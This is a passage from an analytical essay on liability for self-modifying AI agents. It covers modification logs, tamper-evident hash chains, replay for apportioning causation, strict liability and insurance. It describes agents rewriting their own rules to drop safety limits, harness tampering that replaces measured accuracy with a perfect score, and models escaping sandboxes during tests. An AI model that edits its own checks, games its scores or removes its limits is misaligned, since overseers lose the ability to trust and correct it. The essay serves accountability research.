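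The answer works less well for punishment. Shutting down the agent a year later would destroy a system that may have dropped the dangerous rule months earlier, while restoring its old version would be closer to a repair. Defenders can point out that courts fine companies whose guilty managers have long since left, but those fines give shareholders and new managers a reason to behave better. Even so, lawyers have long doubted whether it makes sense to punish something with "no soul to damn" and "no body to kick", a phrase that Mukherjee and Chang cite. An AI agent has no shareholders unless it has owners, and fining the owners directly would be simpler.

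### Who would pay?

A court can sell a ship because the ship is valuable and there is only one of it. The courier's agent owns nothing, and a copy of its software may be worth nothing if anyone can download the same program. Leibo and colleagues' self-supporting agent would have some income. Other agents would have money only if the law required their owners to provide a fund or buy insurance, which it could do without making the agent a legal person.

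A badly designed fund could also protect the owners. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a taxi alleged that the owner of the taxi business had divided it into ten companies, each with two taxis and only the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that this alone did not make the owner personally liable. A courier company could do the same with electronic persons. If it gave each routing agent only $50,000, a cyclist with $400,000 of losses could be left $350,000 short.

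Defenders have two good replies. Suing a ship doesn't necessarily prevent a claim against its owner, and an agent's liability could likewise add to its owner's instead of replacing it. Personhood could also be limited to agents whose owners are dead or unknown, where Leibo and colleagues think it is most useful. This limit is weak because people can make themselves hard to find. MJ Rathbun's operator stayed anonymous and deleted the machine the agent ran on. If the agent had been a legal person, Shambaugh could have sued it, but he would probably have found nothing to seize. Registration before the agent went online might have helped him, but mainly by identifying the operator.

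A related problem arose in Roman law, where slaves were not legal persons but could trade with a fund, called a *peculium*, that their master gave them. Mukherjee and Chang explain that a master who had ordered a transaction was liable for all of it, while a master who had only provided the fund was liable up to its value. In the courier example, this would make the company fully liable if a manager typed in the four-minute rule, but liable only up to the fund's value if the agent wrote it. The company would save money by leaving the agent to write the dangerous rules. Any limit on liability for self-modification creates this incentive unless owners who fail to supervise the changes lose the limit.

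Mukherjee and Chang cite the Roman rule and the punishment of companies as useful legal fictions, but they oppose making AI a legal person. They would have courts examine how the AI system works for evidence about the people behind it. Courts would use the way it pursues goals as a proxy for intent, the way it predicts consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. The court would then use a diagram of causes to connect these features to the developer, the operator and the user, and divide the blame among them.

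This method keeps the owners answerable in court, but it depends on the system's features reflecting human choices. If the agent has removed its own safety rules, a court that examined only the current version could conclude that the software company never included any. The courier's managers could also get credit for a careful rule that the agent added after the crash. The method can still work for a self-modified system if the court has the last version that a person approved and can tell who made each later change.

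## What must a record of modifications contain to show who is responsible?

An investigator needs to know what changed in the system, when and why, who made the change and who approved it. A *modification log* is an audit trail that holds this information. Developers already publish descriptions of their models, but *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these cover only a single moment. A description of the courier's agent on the day of sale would mention the six-minute rule but no later changes.

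### The fields of a useful log

For the courier agent's overnight edit, a log entry might look like this.

| Field | Example | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Exact change | Six minutes became four, and the agent may now use school streets to save time | How the running version differed from the baseline |
| Time | Written at 02:14, first loaded at 06:00 | Which version was running, and how long anyone had to notice |
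| Trigger | Nightly review of late deliveries | Whether the change began with a routine, a manager or an outsider |
| Author | The agent | Whether this was a self-modification |
| Approver | Nobody | Whether a person accepted the risk |
| Tests before and after | Fewer late deliveries, no safety test | What a careful company could have known |
| Restore point | Full copy of the previous version | What the old version would have done, and how to bring it back |

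The author field can mislead on its own. When an impostor got the agent Ash to overwrite its memory, only the trigger would have led an investigator to the impostor. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes software that makes this kind of tracing routine. Its log records every event, including changes to the agent's rules, with an author, a time, contents and a pointer to the event that caused it. An investigator could follow the pointers from the four-minute rule to the nightly review, and then to whoever scheduled that review. Nakajima demonstrated the software on investment research, not on an agent that modifies itself.

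A complete log would also need to include a new copy of any outside document the agent follows, such as the online "constitution" that Ash linked to, each time the document's text changed.

Approval is hard to record reliably. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside. The agent emails a document to the press after a user clicks "confirm" in its chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and that document. This violates the firm's policy because the agent's own software wrote the only sign of consent. Approval of a change to an instruction file should likewise cover the exact new text. Otherwise a manager who agreed to "improve punctuality" might appear to have agreed to vans on school streets. Even a complete record of approval doesn't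 show what the manager understood.

In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), an agent that edits its own software must also record its reasoning and predict which failures each edit will fix and which it might cause. The results of the next round of tests determine whether the edit is kept or reversed. The prediction is more useful to an investigator than the reasoning, because tests can show that it was wrong, while an agent can give a plausible reason for almost anything. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) would require independent authorisation for any change to protected criteria or permissions, which in the courier's case could include the school-street rule.

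### Detecting later changes to the log

A company facing a lawsuit might be tempted to add an approval that nobody gave. Chained hashes make this harder. A *hash* is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data, and almost any change to the data produces a different code. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a permission system for agents, calculates the hash of entry number *n* from the previous entry's hash, the entry's number and its contents:

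hash(n) = H(hash(n − 1), n, contents(n))

Suppose the log has 100 entries and a manager alters entry 40. That entry's hash no longer matches its contents. If the manager recalculates the hash, entry 41 no longer matches, and so on through entry 100.

A manager who controls the whole log can recalculate all 61 hashes. *BioFirewall* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own log, and adds that the same person could delete the latest entries unnoticed, because the first part of a valid chain is also a valid chain. The remedy is to regularly send the latest hash and the number of entries to somebody outside the company. A rewritten or shortened log would then not match the outsider's copy of those details.

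Even this protects only what the log contains. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another design for tamper-evident logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. If the agent's software omits an edit or records a false reason for one, every hash in the log will still be correct.

*Hearsay* (2026) examined 16 software frameworks for running agents and found that in all of them, the program that ran the agent was the only writer of the record. AI and human readers could name what had gone wrong in a run in up to nine cases out of ten, but the best reader noticed only half of the alterations that the researchers had made to the records. Zhao reports from the same work that a hash chain over the program's own log caught none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the program caught all 28.

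The courier therefore needs a second record that the agent does not write. An email passes through a mail server that can keep its own record, but an edit to a local file may never leave the computer. A small program that the agent cannot change could store a copy of the instruction file every time the agent loads it. If two copies differed and the log had no entry for the change, the courier would know that an edit had gone unrecorded.

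Zhao proves, under simplifying assumptions, that a company's own records alone can never confirm a claim such as "a manager approves every edit", because they would look the same if the company had left out an unapproved edit. But a single unapproved edit disproves the claim if the list of approvals is complete. The cyclist's task of disproving the claim is therefore easier than the company's task of confirming it. A careful company has more to gain from a second writer than a careless company does, because it may otherwise be unable to prove that it was careful. The proof assumes that the second writer is accurate and independent, which would be doubtful if the same manager ran both systems.

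### Replaying the accident

With every version on file, an investigator can also test what each one would have done. This fits the argument of Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, a paper from May. By *provenance* they mean a record that links a harm to the parties whose decisions led to it, and they think nobody can assign responsibility for an agent's actions without one. They define a party's causal contribution as

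κ = P(harm with the party's decisions) − P(harm without them)

The next step is to ask whether a reasonably informed party in that position should have foreseen the harm. If so, the party's share of responsibility is proportional to κ, and if not, it is zero. Any remainder falls on institutions, such as regulators or standards bodies, that could have closed the gap but did not. The foreseeability test prevents a company from benefiting from ignorance it could have avoided, but it is all or nothing, so the result depends heavily on how broadly someone describes the harm.

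Nobody can observe κ directly, but replay can approximate it. If the courier's managers had changed the agent's settings to put punctuality first and let it edit its own rules, an investigator could simulate the morning of the crash 200 times with each of three versions of the agent and count the runs in which it sends a van down the school street before nine.

| Version | Harmful runs out of 200 | Risk |
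|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1% |
| With the courier's settings | 20 | 10% |
| After the agent's own edits | 60 | 30% |

The agent's edits account for (60 − 20)/60, or 67%, of the final risk. The courier's settings, together with the edits they allowed, account for (60 − 2)/60, or 97%. The settings alone account for (20 − 2)/60, or 30%.

All three calculations are correct, but they make different comparisons. The software company would prefer 97%, because it puts nearly all the risk after its customer's decision. The courier would prefer 30% and attribute the rest to the agent. A court deciding whether the courier's decision more likely than not caused the harm would answer yes using 97% and no using 30%. The 97% figure seems better for that question, because the managers' decision included permission to edit, and a party that chose to allow changes shouldn't be able to subtract their effect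 afterwards. Whether the managers should have foreseen such edits is a separate question.

The shares can also add up to more than 100%. If the software company had never built self-editing, 20 harmful runs would have remained, so its decision accounts for 67% by the same method. Adding the courier's 97% gives 164%, because 40 of the runs required both decisions. Hu and colleagues' rule of proportion would scale this down to 41% for the software company and 59% for the courier, if the harm was foreseeable to both and no institution was at fault. Choosing this division is a legal decision, because the replay cannot show that it is fair.

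Replay can mislead in other ways. Nakajima's software normally replays a run by reusing the model's stored answers. This confirms what happened, but would give the same result all 200 times. To learn what another version would have done, the investigator must run the model again, and the developer may have withdrawn it by then. The simulation may also misrepresent the traffic or the driver.

With 200 runs per version, the 95% confidence interval for the edits' share is about 47% to 79%, so even this fairly large test can't establish whether the share exceeds one half. The middle version is also artificial, because the test freezes it even though it had permission to edit itself. If the agent had not written the four-minute rule on Monday night, it might have written something similar on Tuesday, so freezing that version probably understates the risk the settings created.

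### Finding a harmful edit among many

A manager can read a one-page instruction file, but some self-improving systems rewrite code in many files at once. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (September 2026), Wang, Zhang and Shao tested whether AI models could review such changes instead. A *harness* is the program around a model that gives it tools, files and instructions. The paper defines tampering as an edit to the harness that makes results look better without any real improvement, or that breaks a condition such as keeping complete records. In one example, two lines in a long and mostly harmless change replace the agent's measured accuracy with a perfect score.

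The researchers started with real changes recorded by three self-improving systems. They had a language model insert pairs of edits. Both edits in a pair were made at the same place and appeared to serve the same purpose, but one was tampering and the other was legitimate. Because the researchers had planted the edits, they knew the right answer in each of about 3,500 test cases.

The best model was right 90.4% of the time when told which lines to judge. Finding those lines without help was harder. Eight general-purpose models found between 25% and 87% of the planted tampering, and the two that found the most also flagged about 9% of the honest edits. An operator who relied on one of these models would miss at least one harmful edit in eight.

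The researchers then used a cheaper model to audit published records from five systems. It reported tampering in all five, in 18% to 85% of rounds. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-editing coding agent described earlier, it reported problems in 63% of rounds, and nearly a third of these concerned how the system recorded results. In the two systems that ran longest, the best agent after 80 to 100 rounds still had some problems from the first ten.

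These are an AI model's findings, not confirmed cases, and they don't imply any intent to deceive. The auditor wrongly flagged 6.3% of the planted honest edits. If a round contained ten honest edits with the same independent risk, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − (1 − 0.063)^10 = 0.48

The true rate of false alarms is probably lower, because the researchers designed the honest edits to resemble tampering. The percentages are too uncertain to use against a developer, but the findings about recording are a good reason to keep the log where the agent cannot edit it.

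### Keeping changes provisional

A log can also record the decision to accept each change. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the agent proposes new rules for itself, but a separate program decides whether to keep them. When the system detects that the agent's performance has stalled or fallen, it notifies the agent, lets the agent write a new rule, and then tests the rule.

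In the main test, the program replays up to three past failures and two past successes with the new rule in place. The rule must raise the score on at least one failure by 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, and must not lower any measured score by that much. The program records which case justified each accepted rule, so an investigator can later see why the program kept it.

Across 16 runs, agents proposed 2,306 rules and the program accepted 1,244. Replay led to 383 of the rejections, and in 211 of those the rule had fixed the original failure but made something else worse. The courier's four-minute rule is this kind of change. Replay would have caught it only if one of the two past successes involved a school street and somebody had included safety among the scores. In the experiments, the scores measured how well the agent did its tasks.

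When replay was impossible, the program tried the new rule in the next three sessions. In the four runs that relied entirely on this method, the program rejected no rules. For the courier, such a trial would mean using the four-minute rule on real roads for three mornings. A log should therefore record when a change was provisional and who agreed to try it on the public.

Small changes can also do harm together. In one run, performance gradually fell below that of the unmodified agent as the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, even though each new rule had to pass a test. Tayebati and colleagues found higher task scores with the system in all 16 comparisons, but only two differences were clearly larger than chance would explain. They did not compare it with an agent that kept every rule it wrote, so they have not shown that the test itself helps. They also call the test "not a certificate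 of causation", and courts should not treat it as one either.

### Duties to keep records

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify a risk or a substantial modification, which seem to include many self-modifications. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for professional operators.

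The duties are weaker than they sound. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, they start in December 2027 at the earliest and probably won't cover a routing agent. The appliedAI Institute, which publishes engineering guidance on the Act, notes that the law does not specify what data to record. Technical standards should eventually do so, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing it updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also shorter than the three-year limit for EU product liability claims, so a company that kept logs only for the minimum period might have deleted the relevant ones before it learned of a claim.

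In the United States, pressure to keep these records could come from shareholders. In *The Ungovernable Machine*, a March 2026 post published by Stanford Law School, Eran Kahana argues that boards already take a legal risk if they let systems rewrite themselves without adequate records. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe a *duty of oversight*. Directors can be liable if they make no real attempt to set up a system that reports serious risks to them, or if they knowingly ignore its warnings. Since a 2023 case about McDonald's, senior officers have owed a similar duty within their own areas of responsibility.

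Kahana treats missing logs as a design choice. A company may turn off permanent logs to make its software faster, or let a model release its own code without a second approval, because monitoring is expensive. In his view, this cost saving makes the failure deliberate and not merely careless. He thinks a logistics company whose routing agent rewrites its scheduling code overnight could make a clearer test case than a leading AI laboratory.

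He concedes that shareholders must show bad faith with specific facts, and that negligence is not enough. Delaware courts dismissed a similar claim against the directors of SolarWinds after hackers used its software to reach thousands of customers. He also concedes that no court has decided that the safety of self-improving AI is important enough to require its own reporting to the board, that nobody has brought such a case, and that the absence of one particular control, such as a permanent log, would not prove a breach.

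Kahana's argument from cost seems the weakest part of his case. A board that considers an expensive precaution and decides against it has acted deliberately, but courts usually leave such decisions to directors. His case is much stronger if somebody told the board that a design would make the system impossible to monitor and the board went ahead without asking for any controls. His argument is about systems that change how they improve themselves, whereas the courier's agent changed only its delivery rules. Any damages would normally go to the company, so the cyclist would benefit only if the threat of a lawsuit led directors to keep better records.

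### Objections to keeping logs

Cost is a weak objection to logging text, because instruction files are tiny and *Agent Flight Recorder* sets a target of less than a thousandth of a second of added time per event. Testing adds much more cost and time. Tayebati and colleagues' system cost 1.72 times as much to run as the unmodified agent and took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long. A small courier could reasonably log every edit but test only changes to rules that affect safety. Hu and colleagues go further in answering the objection, arguing that lack of trust holds agents back more than the cost of records does. That argument may persuade a bank choosing a supplier, but it is little help to a firm whose customers never ask about records.

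Privacy is a more serious problem, because an agent's memory may contain customers' addresses, habits and complaints. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the sensitive contents of each entry and calculates the chain from a fingerprint of them. The company can later erase the contents and still prove that the entry existed, and the erasure is recorded as a new entry. But an investigator can then no longer read what the agent wrote. There is little reason to erase a rule about stopping times, which contains no personal data, but much more reason to erase a note such as "the woman at number 12 never answers before ten". Companies could keep rules for years and delete personal notes sooner, though they would sometimes lose the evidence of what caused an accident.

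Some complete records, such as a list of changed weights, are useless to a reader, and even readable edits can be too numerous to follow. Test results help with both problems, because a judge who cannot interpret a million changed numbers can understand that the new version broke a safety rule 30 times as often. The judge still needs somebody to explain the results and answer questions, because a log only supplies information. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) draws on earlier research that divides accountability into three phases: one party gives information, a second party questions the first, and the second party then reaches a judgment.

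The hardest objection to answer is that a log may be used as evidence against the company that keeps it. Without a file history, nobody has been able to establish who wrote MJ Rathbun's most aggressive lines, and a company might conclude that it is safer not to keep one. EU law has a presumption against defendants who withhold evidence, and American courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence once a lawsuit is likely, but neither rule has much effect on a company that never kept a log.

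Careful companies already have a good reason to keep logs, because the log may be their only proof of care. Careless companies lack that reason, and theirs are the records an injured person most needs. To get them to keep logs, the law would have to leave a company with no log at least as badly off as one with a damaging log. It could, for instance, presume that an unrecorded change caused the harm unless the company proves otherwise. This presumption should apply only to records the company could reasonably have kept given its size, which would nearly always include the change history of a single text file.

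## Would strict liability and insurance close the gap?

A perfect log would not have helped the resident injured by the runaway trolley, because it would have shown that the courier company took reasonable care. Strict liability would remove that obstacle and might also change what companies do before an accident.

### Care, and whether to run the agent at all

The usual economic argument for strict liability comes from the American economist Steven Shavell, who in 1980 distinguished how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. The threat of a negligence claim makes people careful, but it gives them no reason to do less of a dangerous activity, because careful people don't pay for the accidents that still happen. Under strict liability, they pay for those accidents too. LawAI, a research institute, points out in a commentary that people tend to do too much of an activity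 when others bear its risks.

Suppose an agent that edits its own instructions earns its operator $8,000 a year and has a 2% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Having a person approve every edit costs $5,000 and cuts the chance to 0.5%. Under Learned Hand's formula it is negligent to skip the approval step, because it costs less than the harm it prevents:

$5,000 < (0.02 − 0.005) × $1,000,000 = $15,000

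The operator can expect these yearly results, after paying for the step and for any harm it is liable for:

| Operator's choice | Negligence | Strict liability | Strict liability, but only $100,000 in assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the agent with the step | $3,000 | −$2,000 | $2,500 |
| Run it without the step | −$12,000 | −$12,000 | $6,000 |
| Don't run it | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under negligence, the operator pays for the step, runs the agent and keeps $3,000. The remaining 0.5% chance of an accident leaves the victims with an expected loss of $5,000. The agent therefore does more harm than good, but the operator has no reason to stop. Under strict liability, the operator bears that $5,000 and doesn't run the agent. If the agent earned $12,000 instead, the operator would pay for the step, run the agent and compensate anyone it injured.

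A court could in theory reach the same result through negligence by treating not running the agent as another precaution. Giving up the agent would cost the operator $3,000 and prevent $5,000 of expected harm. Courts rarely do this, partly because they would have to work out what the activity is worth. Self-editing may be an exception, since an operator can often switch it off and keep the agent, and a judge can compare the agent with and without self-editing more easily than assess the value of a whole business.

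Bruce Schneier, in *AI and Liability* (2026), expects liability to make many current uses of agents commercially unviable. He also warns that if companies had to pay for employees' mistakes but could blame faulty AI for the same mistakes, they would have an extra reason to replace employees with AI. The courier company would have that reason if it were liable for a careless human route planner but not for the agent.

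### Operators who cannot pay

If the operator has only $100,000 (last column of the table), its expected payment is $2,000 without the approval step and $500 with it. The step would save the operator $1,500 but cost $5,000, so the operator skips it and runs the agent. Victims face an expected loss of $20,000 and can expect to recover a tenth of it.

Under strict liability, the step is worth buying only if the operator has more than about $333,000. Under negligence, the threshold is $250,000, because taking care removes all of the operator's liability instead of three-quarters of it. Strict liability can therefore lead an operator with, say, $300,000 to take less care than it would under negligence.

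*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls people with too few assets to compensate their victims fully "judgment-proof", and finds strong evidence of the problem in studies of environmental harm. It cites a study by the economist Judson Boomhower of an insurance requirement for oil and gas producers in Texas that made it harder to escape liability through bankruptcy. Small producers' environmental results improved substantially and their production fell, much as Shavell's argument predicts. Many people who run agents at home have far less money than an oil company.

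### Lawsuits instead of new rules

The Trump administration wants to rely mainly on lawsuits to close the gap. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws work better than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best assured if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". The White House's Super Intelligence Force has also told companies to report incidents and correct any harm.

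Lawsuits encourage care only if someone is likely to be held liable. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned in the same article that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Bessent's argument therefore seems to support clearer liability more than leaving the law alone.

American courts already apply some forms of strict liability, but these may not help much. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that strict product liability has drifted toward negligence for claims about a product's design or warnings. It considers a truly strict rule, like the one for manufacturing defects, viable for AI.

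Courts also impose strict liability for *abnormally dangerous activities* such as blasting with dynamite. This rule goes back to an 1868 English case, *Rylands v Fletcher*, which made a person liable for the damage if something dangerous they kept escaped. Deven Desai, a professor of business law, argues in The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) that the rule probably covers some AI. Desai compares such an escape to a company losing control of AI software it meant to keep in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other computers.

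The parallel fits the models that broke into other organisations' systems during tests much better than it fits the courier's agent. As Desai acknowledges, the rule does not cover common activities, and planning delivery routes with software is common. The activity must also remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care, but the courier company could have removed most of the danger by locking two rules. In England, the *Rylands* rule now protects only interests in land, so an injured cyclist couldn't use it.

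### Two proposals for strict liability

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Congress cannot vote on the draft until a member introduces it as a bill. In July, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, had published a template for state legislators, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026).

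| | CLAIM Act draft | Future of Life Institute's model bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who is strictly liable | Developers of AI agents | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models |
| For what harm | Harm to third parties | In one event or over 12 months: 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or over $1 billion of property damage; also major disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Which defences fail | That the developer took reasonable care | That it took reasonable care, or that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design |

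Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Trahan's draft would make it easier for third parties such as the cyclist to sue. Much would depend on who counts as the developer. If the term covered only the company that trained the language model, the cyclist would have a claim against the party that knew least about the routing rules, but if it included the software company, the cyclist could also sue the party that built the self-editing.

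The model bill would rarely help a single injured person, but its thresholds count harm from all of a developer's models over a year, so the cyclist's injury could count if the same company's models had caused at least 499 others. The bill addresses self-modification more directly than most. A developer could not argue that a model had changed itself into something its designers never intended, a defense that California's AB 316 only partly rules out. The original developer would also remain liable if a model rewrote its own weights, because what the bill calls the "chain of development" includes only developers, and self-modification adds nobody to it. If another major developer had fine-tuned the model first, the victims could recover the whole loss from either company, and the two would divide it according to how much each contributed.

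The model bill would exempt operators, ordinary software companies, universities and users from the new liability, though victims could still sue them for negligence. It would also void contracts that make others cover a developer's losses. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) defends this allocation by arguing that smaller companies can do little to test or fix the underlying model. That is a good reason when the danger lies in the model, but a poor one when an operator gave an agent permission to drop its safety rules and never looked at the result.

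The threshold that defines a powerful developer could also cause problems. The bill applies it to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run, while the institute's summary applies it to the models themselves. Under the summary's version, a company could avoid liability by training an equally dangerous model more efficiently. A model that later improved itself might also become dangerous without a large training run.

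### Harm too large to pay for

Weil has proposed a broader scheme that includes strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and *punitive damages*, which a court awards on top of compensation. The Berkman Klein Center summarizes his talk on the scheme in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

The punitive damages address a weakness that large companies share with the operator who had only $100,000. An essay in Noema explains that once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care whether it gets worse. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters this large, so courts should make companies pay for the risk before one happens.

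Suppose a self-modifying system has a one in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, which nobody could pay for. The expected loss is $100 million a year. Suppose it also has a one in 20 chance of a small accident with the same cause, such as the agent removing one of its own limits. If a court added $2 billion to the compensation for the small accident, the company's expected extra payment would be

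0.05 × $2 billion = $100 million

and the company would have as much reason to prevent the disaster as if it could pay for it.

The probability of a disaster that has never happened is hard to estimate. American law is also an obstacle because courts usually reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that awards of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. Writing for LawAI, Weil also concedes that the method works badly for disasters that are unlikely to give any warning, and that liability cannot easily deal with a leading laboratory whose progress pushes its rivals to be less cautious. An agent that changes often has more chances to fail in minor ways, so self-modification might produce more warnings, but a court would need records good enough to connect a small failure with a larger danger.

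Weil (2024) nevertheless argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should be central to governing advanced AI. He disagrees with three writers who see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulators act. Those writers have the better argument about risks that give no warning, because a regulator can require tests before anyone is harmed.

### Making the manufacturer pay for what is left

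Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2022) propose a narrower rule, *manufacturer residual liability*, for accidents involving robots. Operators and victims bear the cost of accidents caused by their own negligence, and the manufacturer pays for the rest. Parisi explains in *Liability or no liability?* that the manufacturer pays even if there was no defect or malfunction.

In the example with the $8,000 agent, the operator would still buy the approval step, because skipping it would be negligent. The manufacturer would bear the remaining $5,000 of expected harm and would presumably add it to the price. Running the agent would then leave the operator $2,000 worse off, so the operator would stop. Guerra and colleagues call this a "percolation effect", because the manufacturer's liability reaches the operator through the price. The rule also gives manufacturers a reason to invest in safer designs, which operators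 usually cannot do.

This would fill the gap in the trolley case, because the software company would pay the resident. It suits self-modification because nobody would have to decide whether an edit was a defect. But the software company would have an incentive to argue that the courier had been negligent, and if the courier was negligent and had no money, the resident could still get nothing. A legislature could fix this by requiring the manufacturer to pay the victim first and letting it recover the money from the operator.

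### The case against strict liability

*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) summarises and replies to Kevin Frazier's argument that different liability rules in each American state would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Frazier also thinks it is premature to rely on existing tort law while standards for AI are still developing. The second point is an objection to negligence, since a court can apply strict liability without deciding what a careful developer would have done.

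The worry about innovation is strongest when a system benefits people who don't pay for it. If the $8,000 agent also provided $3,000 of benefits to strangers, perhaps by reducing traffic, running it would produce a net gain to society of $1,000. The operator would still lose $2,000 under strict liability, and would stop running it. A subsidy could solve this without leaving victims to bear the cost, but governments would have to identify which systems deserve one.

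Developers who publish a model's weights for free are always in this position. They receive little of the benefit, cannot see how later copies change and cannot recall them. The Future of Life Institute's bill limits their liability to reasonably foreseeable disasters within five years of release. The limit helps, but it brings back the dispute about how precisely someone must foresee a harm, especially if a copy has been rewriting itself for four years. Still, developers choose to publish weights, and they can test beforehand how easily further training removes a model's safeguards.

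Some politicians want to reduce liability. According to NBC News, Senator Cynthia Lummis's office argued that outdated rules expose developers to "unbounded legal risk" even when trained professionals use their tools. Her bill would protect developers in such cases unless they were reckless or wilfully did wrong. This argument depends on professionals knowing the tools they use, but if a system modifies itself, a doctor who has learned its weaknesses may be using a different system a few months later.

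SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, is almost the reverse of the Future of Life Institute's proposal. Its definition of critical harm includes the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and damage of at least $1 billion. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the bill would protect developers from lawsuits over such harms if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. A developer that was merely careless could therefore escape liability for a disaster while remaining liable for smaller harms, such as a single road accident. A safety report published at release would also reveal little about a system that changed afterwards.

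Others think existing law is enough. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford white paper which argues that an agent's autonomy should not by itself create a responsibility gap. That is right about the original courier case, but it doesn't help the resident injured by the trolley.

### Insuring a system that changes

Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy when people who are liable for harm cannot pay for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains that it must be compulsory because people gain little by insuring against claims they couldn't pay anyway. If the operator with $100,000 had to buy $1 million of cover at a price equal to the expected loss, it would pay $20,000 a year without the approval step and $5,000 with it. It would then face the same choice as a rich operator and would not run the agent.

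This works only if the insurer can tell whether the step is in place. If operators paid the same premium with or without the step, they would lose the reason to buy it. Self-modification makes the problem worse because the risk can change after the insurer has set the price. Suppose an agent has a yearly accident risk of 0.5% when the policy starts. After six months it begins storing new rules in a file that nobody reviews, and the yearly risk returns to 2%. The average for the year is 1.25%, so the expected loss is $12,500, but the insurer has collected only $5,000.

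Past claims are also a poor guide to future ones when every customer's agent has changed differently. If the agents change in the same way, perhaps because they learn from the same feedback, thousands could fail at once, and an insurer that relied on most customers having no accident might not be able to pay. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, reports that insurers also struggle with foreseeability and causation, since it is hard to price a liability when courts haven't decided who bears it.

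Insurers have responded partly by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI into its general liability forms in January 2026. Older policies that don't mention AI may cover it by accident, which insurers call *silent* exposure. Tran notes that major insurers are also piloting policies for losses from chatbots that make things up, and Armilla, a Canadian company, has worked with insurers at Lloyd's of London since 2025 on cover that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did at first. Such cover is close to insurance against drift, but it depends on having measured the baseline version's performance.

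*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes basing insurance premiums on an agent's observed behaviour, where it runs and how much its customers could lose. An insurer that could watch the courier's agent might raise the premium as soon as vans started using school streets, or insist that the company lock the rule. The company would have to share a lot of information about its business, and the insurer would need records that the agent could not alter.

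A cheaper solution for insurers is to refuse to pay for harm caused by unapproved changes, but that would leave victims without money when self-modification caused the harm. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 avoids this for self-driving cars by having the insurer pay an injured third party even if the policyholder made prohibited alterations to the software. The insurer can then recover the money from the policyholder. The exclusion for prohibited alterations concerns only those that the policyholder made or knew about, so it would not normally cover a change that the car made to itself without anyone knowing. A similar rule for other AI agents would protect the cyclist without making the insurer investigate the edit first.

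### Funds for cases insurance cannot cover

Insurance doesn't help if nobody can identify the operator, or if the operator ignored the duty to insure. Britain has this problem with cars, and its motor insurers fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau to compensate victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. A similar fund could compensate people harmed by an agent whose operator nobody can trace, though one limited to physical injuries would not have paid Shambaugh.

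Tran describes similar arrangements for larger risks. Vaccine programmes compensate injured people from a common fund, and governments sometimes act as insurers of last resort for nuclear accidents. Tran questions whether AI should get the same support, since vaccines and energy have public benefits that many private AI systems don't. Making AI companies pay for the fund would answer part of this objection. But if every company paid the same amount, careful companies would subsidise careless ones. Contributions would therefore have to reflect risk, and the fund would have the same problem as insurers in measuring the risk of systems that keep changing.

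### Payment without blame

Strict liability, backed by compulsory insurance and a fund, could close most of the liability gap for physical injuries. The claimant would still have to show that the AI system caused the harm, which may be hard if nobody kept the old version.

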